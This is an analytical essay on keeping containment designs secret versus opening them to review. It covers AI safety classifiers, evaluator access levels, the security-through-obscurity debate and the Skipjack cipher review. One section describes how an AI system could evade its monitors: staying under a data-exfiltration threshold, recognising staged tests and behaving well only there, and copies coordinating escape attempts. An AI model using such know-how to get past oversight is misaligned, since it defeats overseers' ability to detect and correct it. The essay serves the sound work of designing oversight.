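# Secret containment designs and independent review

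## Containment measures, the reasons for hiding them and the kinds of review

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, to stop its Claude AI models from helping people with biological weapons. It has published an outline of how they work. Some classifiers block requests in real time, and more powerful ones run offline and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the block. Anthropic gave much more detail to testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they received the architecture of the safeguards, their documented vulnerabilities, the specific requests that the rules prohibit, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. A member of the public who wants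 to know whether the block works has the outline and must rely on other people's accounts for most of the rest.

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four companies now say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards. Once a company can no longer say that its model is too weak to help a would-be attacker, the case for releasing the model depends on the filter. The company has a legitimate reason for not showing the filter to everyone, since a full list of what it catches would also reveal what it misses.

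Governments and companies have run into the same difficulty with secret ciphers, laboratories that handle lethal pathogens, and nuclear warheads. All three involve a containment measure, which is anything people use to keep a dangerous system, agent or body of knowledge from doing harm outside set limits. Examples include a sealed laboratory, an isolated computing environment, a monitor that watches an AI system, and a filter that blocks its answers.

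### The four layers of a design

People talk about a "secret design" as if it were one thing, but most such designs are only partly secret, and it helps to split them into four layers:

- The general method is the idea of how the measure works, for instance that a classifier reads each request and blocks the forbidden ones.
- The exact composition is whatever someone would need to rebuild it: settings, word lists, thresholds, code.
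- The test results are the figures on how well it held when somebody tried to break it.
- The record of failures covers what went wrong in use and the weaknesses that the owner already knows about.

An owner can hide or publish each layer separately. A company can report how many attacks its filter stopped and keep the code secret, or it can release the code without testing it. Anthropic published the method behind its classifiers and showed government testers parts of the composition and the known weaknesses.

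The layers also differ in how much their details would help an attacker. Knowing that a filter exists helps him very little, because he finds that out the first time it refuses him. Knowing the threshold at which it blocks helps more, since he can try to word a request so that it scores just below. Disclosing an unrepaired weakness would help him a lot, while disclosing one that the owner repaired two years ago would mostly help the public judge how careful the owner has been. The risk that details could help someone defeat a layer may therefore be a good reason to hide one layer and a poor reason to hide the next. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint about secret government testing of AI models, arguing that specific, targeted restrictions could protect what a hacker might use without hiding the whole process.

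### Why owners hide them

The most familiar reason for hiding containment measures is that disclosure helps attackers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that leaked details of a model's guardrails could help people bypass them. Cryptographers have long distrusted security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a protection works. Their rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a changeable key.

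Another worry is that publishing a measure could reveal the threat it guards against. Whoever builds a filter against questions about weapons has to describe the dangerous questions somewhere, and often the dangerous answers too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of test transcripts that contain information about specific pathogens. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't resolve this worry, because the information is itself dangerous and publishing it would do harm even if the filter were perfect.

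Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their safeguard designs secret. Better safeguards let a company release a model that it would otherwise have to hold back, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a safeguard's design is therefore valuable to competitors.

The last reason is to avoid embarrassment, a motive few owners are likely to admit. Bucknall and colleagues list reputational risk among the incentives for hiding safety measures, and they add that a company may keep its training data private to protect itself from copyright claims. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argues that withholding a model from the public on safety grounds serves Anthropic's image and keeps experts from validating its claims. She also notes that the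 company gave no false-positive rates. Her point about validation holds whatever the company's motives were. Her point about image is harder to establish, a difficulty that extends well beyond Anthropic.

When a passage is redacted, meaning removed from a document before publication, readers cannot see why, and the same passage can be dangerous, valuable and embarrassing at once. The clearest recent example concerns the speed of AI research rather than a safeguard, but it leaves readers with the same problem. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that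 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may well be true, but a reader cannot tell whether the danger alone would have justified the cuts or whether the commercial reason was the main one.

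The same overlap occurs in other cases. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

A reviewer can sometimes help readers guess why something was removed. When METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's safety tests of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. The reference would probably have been of little use to an attacker. METR reported the cut and said that its conclusions had not changed. The statement about its conclusions matters more than the report of the cut. A redaction is material if its content would affect a reader's judgement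 of the document's conclusions, and somebody who has seen the whole text has to say whether it is.

### The forms of review, from weakest to strongest

A review is independent if the design's owner neither employs nor directs the reviewers, and the reviewers control their own conclusions. Many checks described as external do not meet this definition.

The weakest kind of review relies on the owner's own statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records an extreme case in which xAI said in a survey that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers. An outsider can do almost nothing with such a statement. An attestation, which is a formal signed statement that a fact is true where the owner cannot show the evidence, is somewhat better because it commits a particular person or company to a particular claim. Charnock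 and colleagues mention that METR once obtained an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. But an attestation still relies on the owner's word, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies "checking their own homework" has a poor track record in other industries.

The next level of review is black-box testing, in which the tester sends requests to the system and examines the responses without seeing the design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because repeated queries show how that particular system behaves, whatever its owner claims about its insides. The tester cannot, however, establish that no successful attack exists. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues,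 2024) recommends adding white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to related documents, code, data and internal findings.

Cleared reviewers supply some or all of that. A cleared reviewer is an outsider who may see secret material on condition of not publishing it, as the CAISI and AISI testers did with Anthropic's classifiers. This arrangement is supposed to settle a conflict described by Bucknall and colleagues, in which the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, *P*<sub>M</sub>, overlaps with the information that the evaluator needs, *R*<sub>E</sub> (*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The evaluator also has secrets, above all the test questions, since a company that saw them could train its model to pass. If the owner needs something that the evaluator wants to hide, the problem is mutual. Clearing a reviewer addresses the owner's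 side of the problem by letting one trusted person see the information in the overlap. An information barrier addresses the same side with equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

Under cleared review, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the owner, so the reviewer's terms of work matter a great deal. A non-disclosure agreement can keep embarrassing findings secret as well as dangerous ones. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. The newest version of the role is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. When Anthropic announced its first such partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded assessors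 should see or how they should report it.

Full publication is the strongest form of review because anyone can check the design without asking permission. It is not sufficient, though, because someone competent still has to do the checking. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems, partly because many details are legitimately confidential and partly because they take expertise to interpret. Every form of review is also limited by the available tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results provide much evidence about behaviour outside the test settings.

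### Three levels of access for AI evaluation

A "cleared" reviewer may have anything from a week with a chat window to free access to the whole building. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Starting from that code, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to make the differences explicit, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

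| | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about the safeguards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, read its written reasoning, switch the filters on and off, use a version without safety training | A list of them, the architecture of the filters, figures on their performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on chosen data, see the probabilities it assigns to words, see how the filters score each text | Nothing further | At least 20 business days |
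| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states, and test the filters separately from the model | Also the thresholds, the data used for safety training, the rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

At AL1 an evaluator will find obvious weaknesses and can roughly estimate how much the filters contribute by running the same requests with and without them. But he can sample only a tiny part of the possible requests, so the result depends heavily on which tricks he tries. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears). An AL1 evaluation can therefore provide strong evidence of a problem but only weak evidence of safety.

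An AL2 evaluator misses fewer dangers than an AL1 evaluator. He can retrain the model on chosen data, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed. He can use the word probabilities to estimate directly how often the model would produce a given answer, where an AL1 evaluator would have to ask many times and count. He can also see the filters' scores, which lets him aim his attacks. He still cannot look inside the filters, and he can miss harmful behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues also credit AL2 with longer testing periods, although the minimum they list is the same as for AL1.

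At AL3 the evaluator can look for signs inside the model that it is lying or deliberately underperforming, test the classifiers in isolation, and compare the company's reported results with the full internal transcripts. A leak would also do the most damage at this level. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements can probably contain the risk, and that the leading companies can clearly provide AL2 already. That seems plausible for AL2, but there was less evidence for AL3 because, by their account, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

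Of the four layers, the scheme discloses the general method and a good part of the test results at AL1, and most of the exact composition only at AL3. The record of failures has no settled place. Charnock and colleagues put a list of tracked incidents and known vulnerabilities in the most basic tier of disclosure, but it does not appear in the contents of any of the three levels.

Even AL3 does not protect an evaluator from a deceptive company. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer might swap model versions between the test and the release, and they suggest unique version identifiers as a partial remedy. A separate scale from Brundage and colleagues, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), grades how much confidence an audit deserves rather than what the auditor receives. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top of that scale, and Brundage and colleagues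 consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

Practice has moved away from what the paper describes, in both directions. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week to do their work. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers of its own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These tiers differ in the right to publish, which AL1 to AL3 do not cover. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, while those in the upper two do not, though the company can still require redactions.

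### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow differ a great deal in technology and in period. The same five questions apply to each:

1. What does the owner hide? The answer should name the layer, since "the design" is usually too vague to argue about.
2. From whom? Attackers, competitors, regulators, the public and the reviewers themselves are different audiences, and a measure that is secret from one may be open to another.
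3. Why? This takes in both the stated reason and any other reason that would explain the same secrecy.
4. Who may look, at what, and what may they say afterwards?
5. What does the public learn?

The answer to the last of these questions can fall between "everything" and "nothing". In the study of Anthropic's research speed, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the table cannot check the conclusions, but they know which ones rest on evidence they have not seen.

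## Does hiding a design make it safer?

The argument over secret designs began with military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not need secrecy and that its capture by the enemy must do no harm. The other five were that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, have a key that users could remember without notes and change whenever they liked, work over the telegraph, be portable and need only one operator, and be simple enough to use under strain.

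Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the tables, codebooks and machines that people need in order to apply the cipher, not the key. He worried about how many people have to hold them. Even if junior staff are loyal, he wrote, a secret apparatus carried by many units may fall into enemy hands in any battle. An army that depends on such a secret has to restrict the cipher to its top commanders, which defeats much of the purpose of having one. He gave an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

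Claude Shannon, who worked out a mathematical theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim. Both versions tell a designer what to assume about the enemy, and neither requires the design to be published. An owner may keep the design secret, and that may slow an attacker down, but the protection must still work if the design becomes known. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalizes from the 1883 list that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

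In *Friday Star Wars*, Adam Shostack illustrates the rule with a castle. Its owner can reasonably rely on keeping the patrol routes secret because he can change them tonight. He can't move the walls or the water supply, so he should assume that besiegers will find out where they are. Modern containment measures differ in much the same way. A laboratory can change its guards' schedule in an afternoon but would have to rebuild to change its ventilation. A company can adjust the threshold at which a filter blocks a request far more easily than it can replace the filter's underlying method.

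Keys have another advantage over designs, according to CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. If the owner generates a key at random, he can calculate how hard it is to guess. A random eight-digit code, for example, gives an attacker one chance in 100 million per guess. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for the chance that someone will guess, steal or work out a design. The post adds that armies often have to rely on obscurity anyway. The captain of a troopship, for example, can't encrypt the ship, so he has to keep its route secret.

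### The case for openness and the case for some obscurity

Some engineers go further than Kerckhoffs and argue that publication makes a system safer. Bellovin and Bush (2002) made this case in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They argue that hiding a flaw makes it less likely that anyone will repair it and more likely that someone will exploit it. Outside analysts find weaknesses that the designers missed, and users who know about a weakness can protect themselves until it is fixed.

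Bellovin and Bush argue that secrecy fails because people in parts of the hacker world gain status by passing on flaws, so news of a flaw spreads quickly among attackers. Security professionals who keep quiet about the same flaw prevent other defenders from learning about it. Bellovin and Bush cite a weakness in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, that attackers knew about long before most defenders did. They think the silence probably delayed the cryptographic protections the system needed. However, they want the maker of a faulty product to get a short, reasonable warning before anyone publishes the flaw.

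In *Increased Security Through Open Source*, Hoepman and Jacobs distinguish a system's *security* (the number and severity of its flaws) from its *exposure* (the likelihood of a successful attack) and its *risk* (exposure combined with the damage an attack would do). Publishing a program's source code adds no flaws, so its security doesn't change. Its exposure probably goes up, since attackers can now see the existing flaws. Hoepman and Jacobs expect exposure to fall again as outsiders find and repair flaws, and programmers to take more care when strangers will read their work. They cite evidence that open-source projects release repairs almost twice as fast as the makers of closed software.

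Their most useful point for somebody deciding whether to trust a containment measure is probably that a closed system's exposure may look low while it is actually high, because attackers have been learning about it in private. Outsiders can't measure the gap. Two leaks illustrate this. When the code of some Diebold voting machines appeared on the internet, researchers found terrible programming errors in it. When parts of the Windows NT code leaked, somebody published an attack based on them within days. I think the Windows leak, like any such leak, supports both sides, because secrecy had apparently been holding some attackers back, and that protection ended as soon as the code was out.

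Gene Spafford helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s and later came to think people had misunderstood it. In *Security Through Obscurity*, published by CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, he argues that defenders want attacks to take more work and be easier to notice. Secrecy helps with both, since attackers who don't know the design have to probe for it, and probing can give them away. Spafford also points out that most software is full of flaws nobody has found yet, and that this ignorance protects its users every day. He objects to secrecy as the *primary* protection, because such a system has little or no protection left once the secret is out. He also thinks no owner can keep a known flaw secret indefinitely.

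Spafford and the advocates of openness agree that a system shouldn't depend on a secret design. They disagree more about how to handle a newly found flaw. Spafford blames people who publish attacks to force a repair, and some evidence supports him. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and more widely, and it raised the risk of a first attack. These findings concern unrepaired flaws, though, so they are much weaker evidence about publishing a general method.

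These arguments may not fully apply outside ordinary software. Hoepman and Jacobs limit theirs to general-purpose computer systems, and say that different considerations may apply to devices whose software the owner can't easily repair. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns that people in AI have borrowed conclusions from the debate about software flaws. Disclosure often favours the defence in software, but elsewhere its effect depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible.

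### Swire's model of first and repeated attacks

Soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, and cryptographers say that there is no security through obscurity. Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain how both groups could be right about their own problems. Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, treats disclosure as having two separate effects, one on attackers and one on defenders. Each may be large or small, which gives four situations:

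| | Disclosure helps defenders a little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that publishes the location of its minefield helps the enemy and gains almost nothing, because it can tell its own troops privately and order them to act. The maker of a popular program can't privately reach its millions of users or order them to install a repair. Disclosure therefore helps defend the program more than it helps defend the minefield. Deciding whether to disclose is hard when disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot.

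How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on what they can find out anyway. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (early draft, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against the next if the first survived, had friends watching or told the world where it was. Secrecy is therefore most useful when an attacker gets only one attempt and can neither learn from it nor help others learn from it.

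Software usually meets none of these conditions. Suppose a designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways into a program, and triggering any of them permanently freezes the program. A burglar facing those odds in a real building would probably not try to break in, but a hacker with many copies of the program loses only one copy with each wrong move, and can keep trying until they find the twelfth way in and post it online.

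A defender can regain some of the advantage of surprise by digging several pits and moving them unpredictably between attacks. He can also use defences that attackers don't notice. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but he can walk past a hidden camera without knowing. AI safeguards differ in the same way. When a filter refuses a request, the user knows immediately that he has hit it and can reword the request. Classifiers that run offline, like some of those Anthropic uses to look for jailbreaks, reveal much less, at least until the company acts on what they find.

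Critics doubted that software often faces anything like a first attack. Aitel (2004), in an exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that an attacker can't always do this if the program is on somebody else's computer. Swire's answer partly holds for AI models that people can use only through a developer's servers, since the developer can watch the attempts and close accounts, but it doesn't hold for a model that anyone can download.

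Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that Swire's argument depends on how much attackers learn from each attack, which Swire calls *L*, and that *L* is hard to estimate. A defender who sets *L* too low will think attackers need weeks to work something out when they need days. Shostack added that attackers trade information in an underground market, and outsiders don't know how good that market is. Swire replied that *L* was often hard to estimate.

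The estimate may also be biased, because the people best placed to estimate *L* often prefer a low number. Swire argued in a 2001 draft that government agencies, which face no competition, have strong incentives to hide more about computer security than is good for society, and that companies with monopoly power tend to do the same.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, took a more mathematical approach. He showed that under ideal conditions, opening a design helps attackers and defenders equally, so in the long run it doesn't change how often attacks succeed. He first presented this result in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

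The proof borrows a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Imagine a system with many flaws, and suppose that a day of random probing turns up a particular flaw at an average rate *r*. The chance that the flaw is still undiscovered after *t* days of testing is e<sup>−rt</sup>. If the owner repairs each flaw as soon as a tester finds it, then this one contributes on average

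*r* × e<sup>−rt</sup>

to the failure rate that remains. Testers have almost certainly found any flaw with a rate far above 1/*t*. Flaws with rates far below 1/*t* mostly survive, but they turn up so rarely that each adds very little. The contribution is greatest when *r* = 1/*t*, where it comes to about 0.37/*t*. A system that started with *N* flaws can therefore have a remaining failure rate of at most 0.37*N*/*t*.

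That is only a ceiling. To get the actual rate we need to know how the flaws are distributed, and Anderson's appendix argues that in a large system, after long testing, their density is close to *K*/*r*. In plain terms, there are about as many flaws that take between 10 and 100 days to find as flaws that take between 100 and 1,000. Adding up the contributions over all values of *r* gives

*E* = ∫ *r* × (*K*/*r*) × e<sup>−rt</sup> d*r* = *K* ∫ e<sup>−rt</sup> d*r* = *K*/*t*

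The constant *K* reflects how flawed the system was initially. Halving the failure rate takes twice as much testing, so reliability improves slowly.

Now suppose the owner hides the design. This slows testers by a factor *a* and attackers by a factor *b*. The testers' *t* days do only as much good as *t*/*a* days with the design would have done, so somebody who *did* have the design would find the remaining flaws at a rate of *aK*/*t*. Attackers who don't have it find them *b* times more slowly:

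failure rate = (*a*/*b*) × *K*/*t*

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, because secrecy has made the flaws harder to exploit by the same factor as it has increased the number left in place.

Suppose, for illustration, that outside testers have probed a system with *K* = 1 for 1,000 days, and that anyone without the design works ten times slower.

| Who has the design? | *a* | *b* | Successful attacks per attacker-day |
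|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Neither testers nor attackers | 10 | 10 | 1/1,000 |
| Testers only | 1 | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| Attackers only, because they stole it | 10 | 1 | 1/100 |

With a closed design, 1,000 days of testing achieve only what 100 days would with an open one. A thief with the plans would then succeed about once in 100 days. An attacker without them takes ten times as long, which returns the rate to once in 1,000 days. Anderson also derives the improvement from slowing only the attackers. He does not discuss the stolen design, but the same formula covers it. The owner's announced policy could be identical in the last three rows, yet the worst of their results is a hundred times worse than the best.

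Cleared review aims for the 1/10,000 by letting some testers see the design while keeping it from attackers. But the result also depends on the number of testing days, and a company may clear far fewer people than publication would attract. In this example, cleared review does better than publication only if the reviewers put in more than 100 days, a tenth of the 1,000 that public testers would have given. Five people working for 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for basic access, would only match publication. If the design then leaked, attackers would succeed once in 100 days instead of once in 1,000. However, Hoepman and Jacobs concede that qualified people may never look at open code, and if few do, a small cleared team could easily be better.

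### What an owner would have to measure

Anderson thought that real systems depart from the ideal. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums. The theorem was still useful because economists could use it to identify which conditions to examine. Anderson's result is useful in the same way, and the conditions to examine are the two slowdowns, the amount of testing, and the initial quality of the design.

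The testers' slowdown is the easiest of these to estimate. An owner could give two equally skilled teams the same containment measure, show only one of them the design, and compare how long they take to find flaws. Anderson cites a suggestion that the slowdown factor is between 3 and 5 for mature software. The attackers' slowdown is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much they learn from each attempt (Swire's *L*) and on whether anyone has stolen the design, which the owner may not know.

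Counting days of testing isn't enough either, because some testers are much better than others. Anderson says that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the system. A hundred days of testing by people that motivated may find more flaws than a thousand days by an unmotivated contractor.

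The formula also assumes that the owner repairs every flaw immediately. One study of IBM's mainframe software found that the company fixed a flaw the eighth time somebody reported it. Anderson's group once gave a vendor a grace period before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame. Such delays are a reason to publish flaws eventually, since an owner who expects a flaw to stay secret has less reason to fix it quickly. Openness may also improve the initial design, if people work more carefully when they expect others to look. That would lower *K* in the formula, and the open design would be safer even with equal slowdowns.

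Two further assumptions look shaky for containment measures in particular. One is that flaws are independent, so that finding one doesn't help with the next. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with special processors whose design few outsiders had looked at. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. A long quiet period had shown mainly that nobody was trying. (The owners of Skipjack, a cipher, and of the encryption algorithms for TETRA, a radio communication standard, also kept their designs secret for years, and Skipjack and the TETRA algorithms fared very differently once outsiders saw them.)

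The other assumption is that there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful. A sealed laboratory may have only three serious weaknesses, so a great deal depends on whether someone happens to find the right one. Very large systems have the opposite problem. Anderson considers one with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them, but a defender who searches for a million hours is still very unlikely to have found that same flaw.

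In *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*, Roger Johnston of Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a "Vulnerability Disclosure Index" to help people decide how much to reveal about a weakness and to whom. He calls the index semi-quantitative, which seems to be about as precise as the subject allows. Much of what an outsider would need to judge a claim that secrecy helps (how long testers worked, what they could see, what they found, how quickly the owner repaired it) is in the test results and the record of failures. An owner can often release a good deal of that without revealing the exact composition of the measure.

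### When the contained system can read about its containment

If a developer publishes the details of how it contains an AI system, the system itself may learn them, because it is trained on enormous quantities of published text and may also be able to search the web. A laboratory that publishes its plans for containing a virus doesn't face this risk, because the virus can't read them.

The argument for withholding containment designs is that a system could use the details to evade them. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm whenever a system sends out more than a certain amount of data in an hour, a system that knew the limit could stay just below it. Disclosure is an even greater problem for staged tests, in which a developer puts a system in an invented situation to see whether it breaks the rules when it has the chance. If the script is public, the system may recognise the test and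 behave well only there, and the developer would wrongly take the result as evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. Publication is also hard to undo, because later systems may learn from the same text.

But under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume the system knows the design. Published documents are only one way for it to find out. It might learn the limits by trial and error, find them in internal files, or have helped write the monitoring software. Swire's conditions for secrecy to fail could all hold at once, since a system could make many attempts, learn from each and pass the lessons to other copies of itself.

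The earlier figures give a rough idea of how little a tenfold slowdown might help. A thousand copies trying to break out would add up to 1,000 attacker-days each day. At a success rate of 1/1,000 per attacker-day, the model predicts about one success a day, and at 1/10,000, about one every ten days. This overstates the danger, because copies of the same system would probably try many of the same things, but the extra nine days are still too few to rely on.

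A developer could also withhold details from the system without withholding them from the public, by leaving the documents out of the training data and blocking them from the system's web searches. This is imperfect, since other people will quote and summarise the documents, and other developers may train on them. But unlike a blanket rule of secrecy, it would let the public read the documents.

It seems better for a developer to design and test the containment as if the system had read everything about it, and then keep secret whatever is easy to replace. The script of a staged test is a reasonable secret if the developer can write a new one. Random choices are better still, because they work like a key. If a developer announced that its staff read one in every hundred transcripts, chosen at random, the system would still not know which ones. The developer could also calculate that if a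 system misbehaved in 100 transcripts, staff would have about a 63% chance of reading at least one of them.

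## Two secret ciphers, Skipjack and TETRA

In 1993 the US government proposed putting a secret cipher called Skipjack into ordinary telephones. Around the same time, a European standards body was producing secret ciphers for TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, railways and power companies now use in much of the world. Both organizations wanted to offer encryption without letting strong encryption spread freely, so each included a containment measure in its scheme. The US government let five outsiders examine Skipjack and publish their conclusions. The European body gave the TETRA ciphers only to companies that promised not to discuss them, and nobody published a thorough analysis until 2023.

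### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at the company's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes ciphers for the US government and breaks those used by others, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and in return the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

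The White House announced the scheme on April 16, 1993. Its centrepiece was a chip called Clipper, which combined a strong cipher with a way for police to get the key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Nobody had to use it. But US law treated encryption as a munition, and companies could freely export products containing the new chip, which they couldn't do with other strong encryption. The chip worked in four steps:

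1. Two devices agree on a session key, a fresh 80-bit number that encrypts one call.
2. The sending chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own permanent "unit key". It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect tampering. It then encrypts all 128 bits with a "family key" that every chip shares. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
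3. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt the call until it has a valid LEAF.
4. Police who intercept the call use the family key to read the serial number. If they have legal authority, two federal agencies each give them half of the unit key, and with the two halves they can recover the session key.

The LEAF was the containment measure. It was supposed to let everyone have strong encryption while keeping criminals within reach of a wiretap.

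In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) give two reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that worked with Clipper telephones but sent a useless LEAF, which would give its users the government's strong encryption without the wiretap. The cipher also used design techniques typical of ciphers that protect classified information, and foreign analysts might have learned those techniques from it. The government was therefore keeping Skipjack secret to protect the wiretap and its other ciphers, not the callers.

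### Five reviewers in five weeks

Critics asked why anyone should trust an unpublished cipher from a spy agency. The White House had partly anticipated this objection. When it announced the scheme, it promised that "respected experts from outside the government" would see the confidential details and report publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the government, invited eleven people, and six declined. Reviewers had to obtain a security clearance and agree to discuss their findings without revealing how the cipher worked.

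The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. The panel was not completely independent, because AT&T was about to sell telephones containing the chip and Maher kept working on them during the review.

They first met from June 21 to 23, 1993. The cipher's designer described it in full, with the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's own evaluation team explained how his people had tried to break it. Other staff briefed the panel on the LEAF, the making of keys and the chip's defences against people who might take it apart. Then the reviewers separated:

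- Brickell specified a set of tests.
- Denning ran those and others at the NSA, whose staff helped with the programming, and took suggestions from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford.
- Kent compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew.
- Maher worked on a way to assess the risks.
- Tuchman looked at how well the chip resisted reverse engineering.

They met again from July 19 to 21 and dated their report July 28, a little over five weeks after they had started. The two meetings took 30 person-days, not counting any work they did in between. By comparison, dozens of NSA evaluators had attacked the cipher, many of them for at least a year. Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken "many man-years", so they concentrated on checking the NSA's process and added some tests of their own.

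The first of their three conclusions concerned exhaustive search, in which an attacker tries every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, and Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing public cipher. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993. Anyone could check this because the key length was public.

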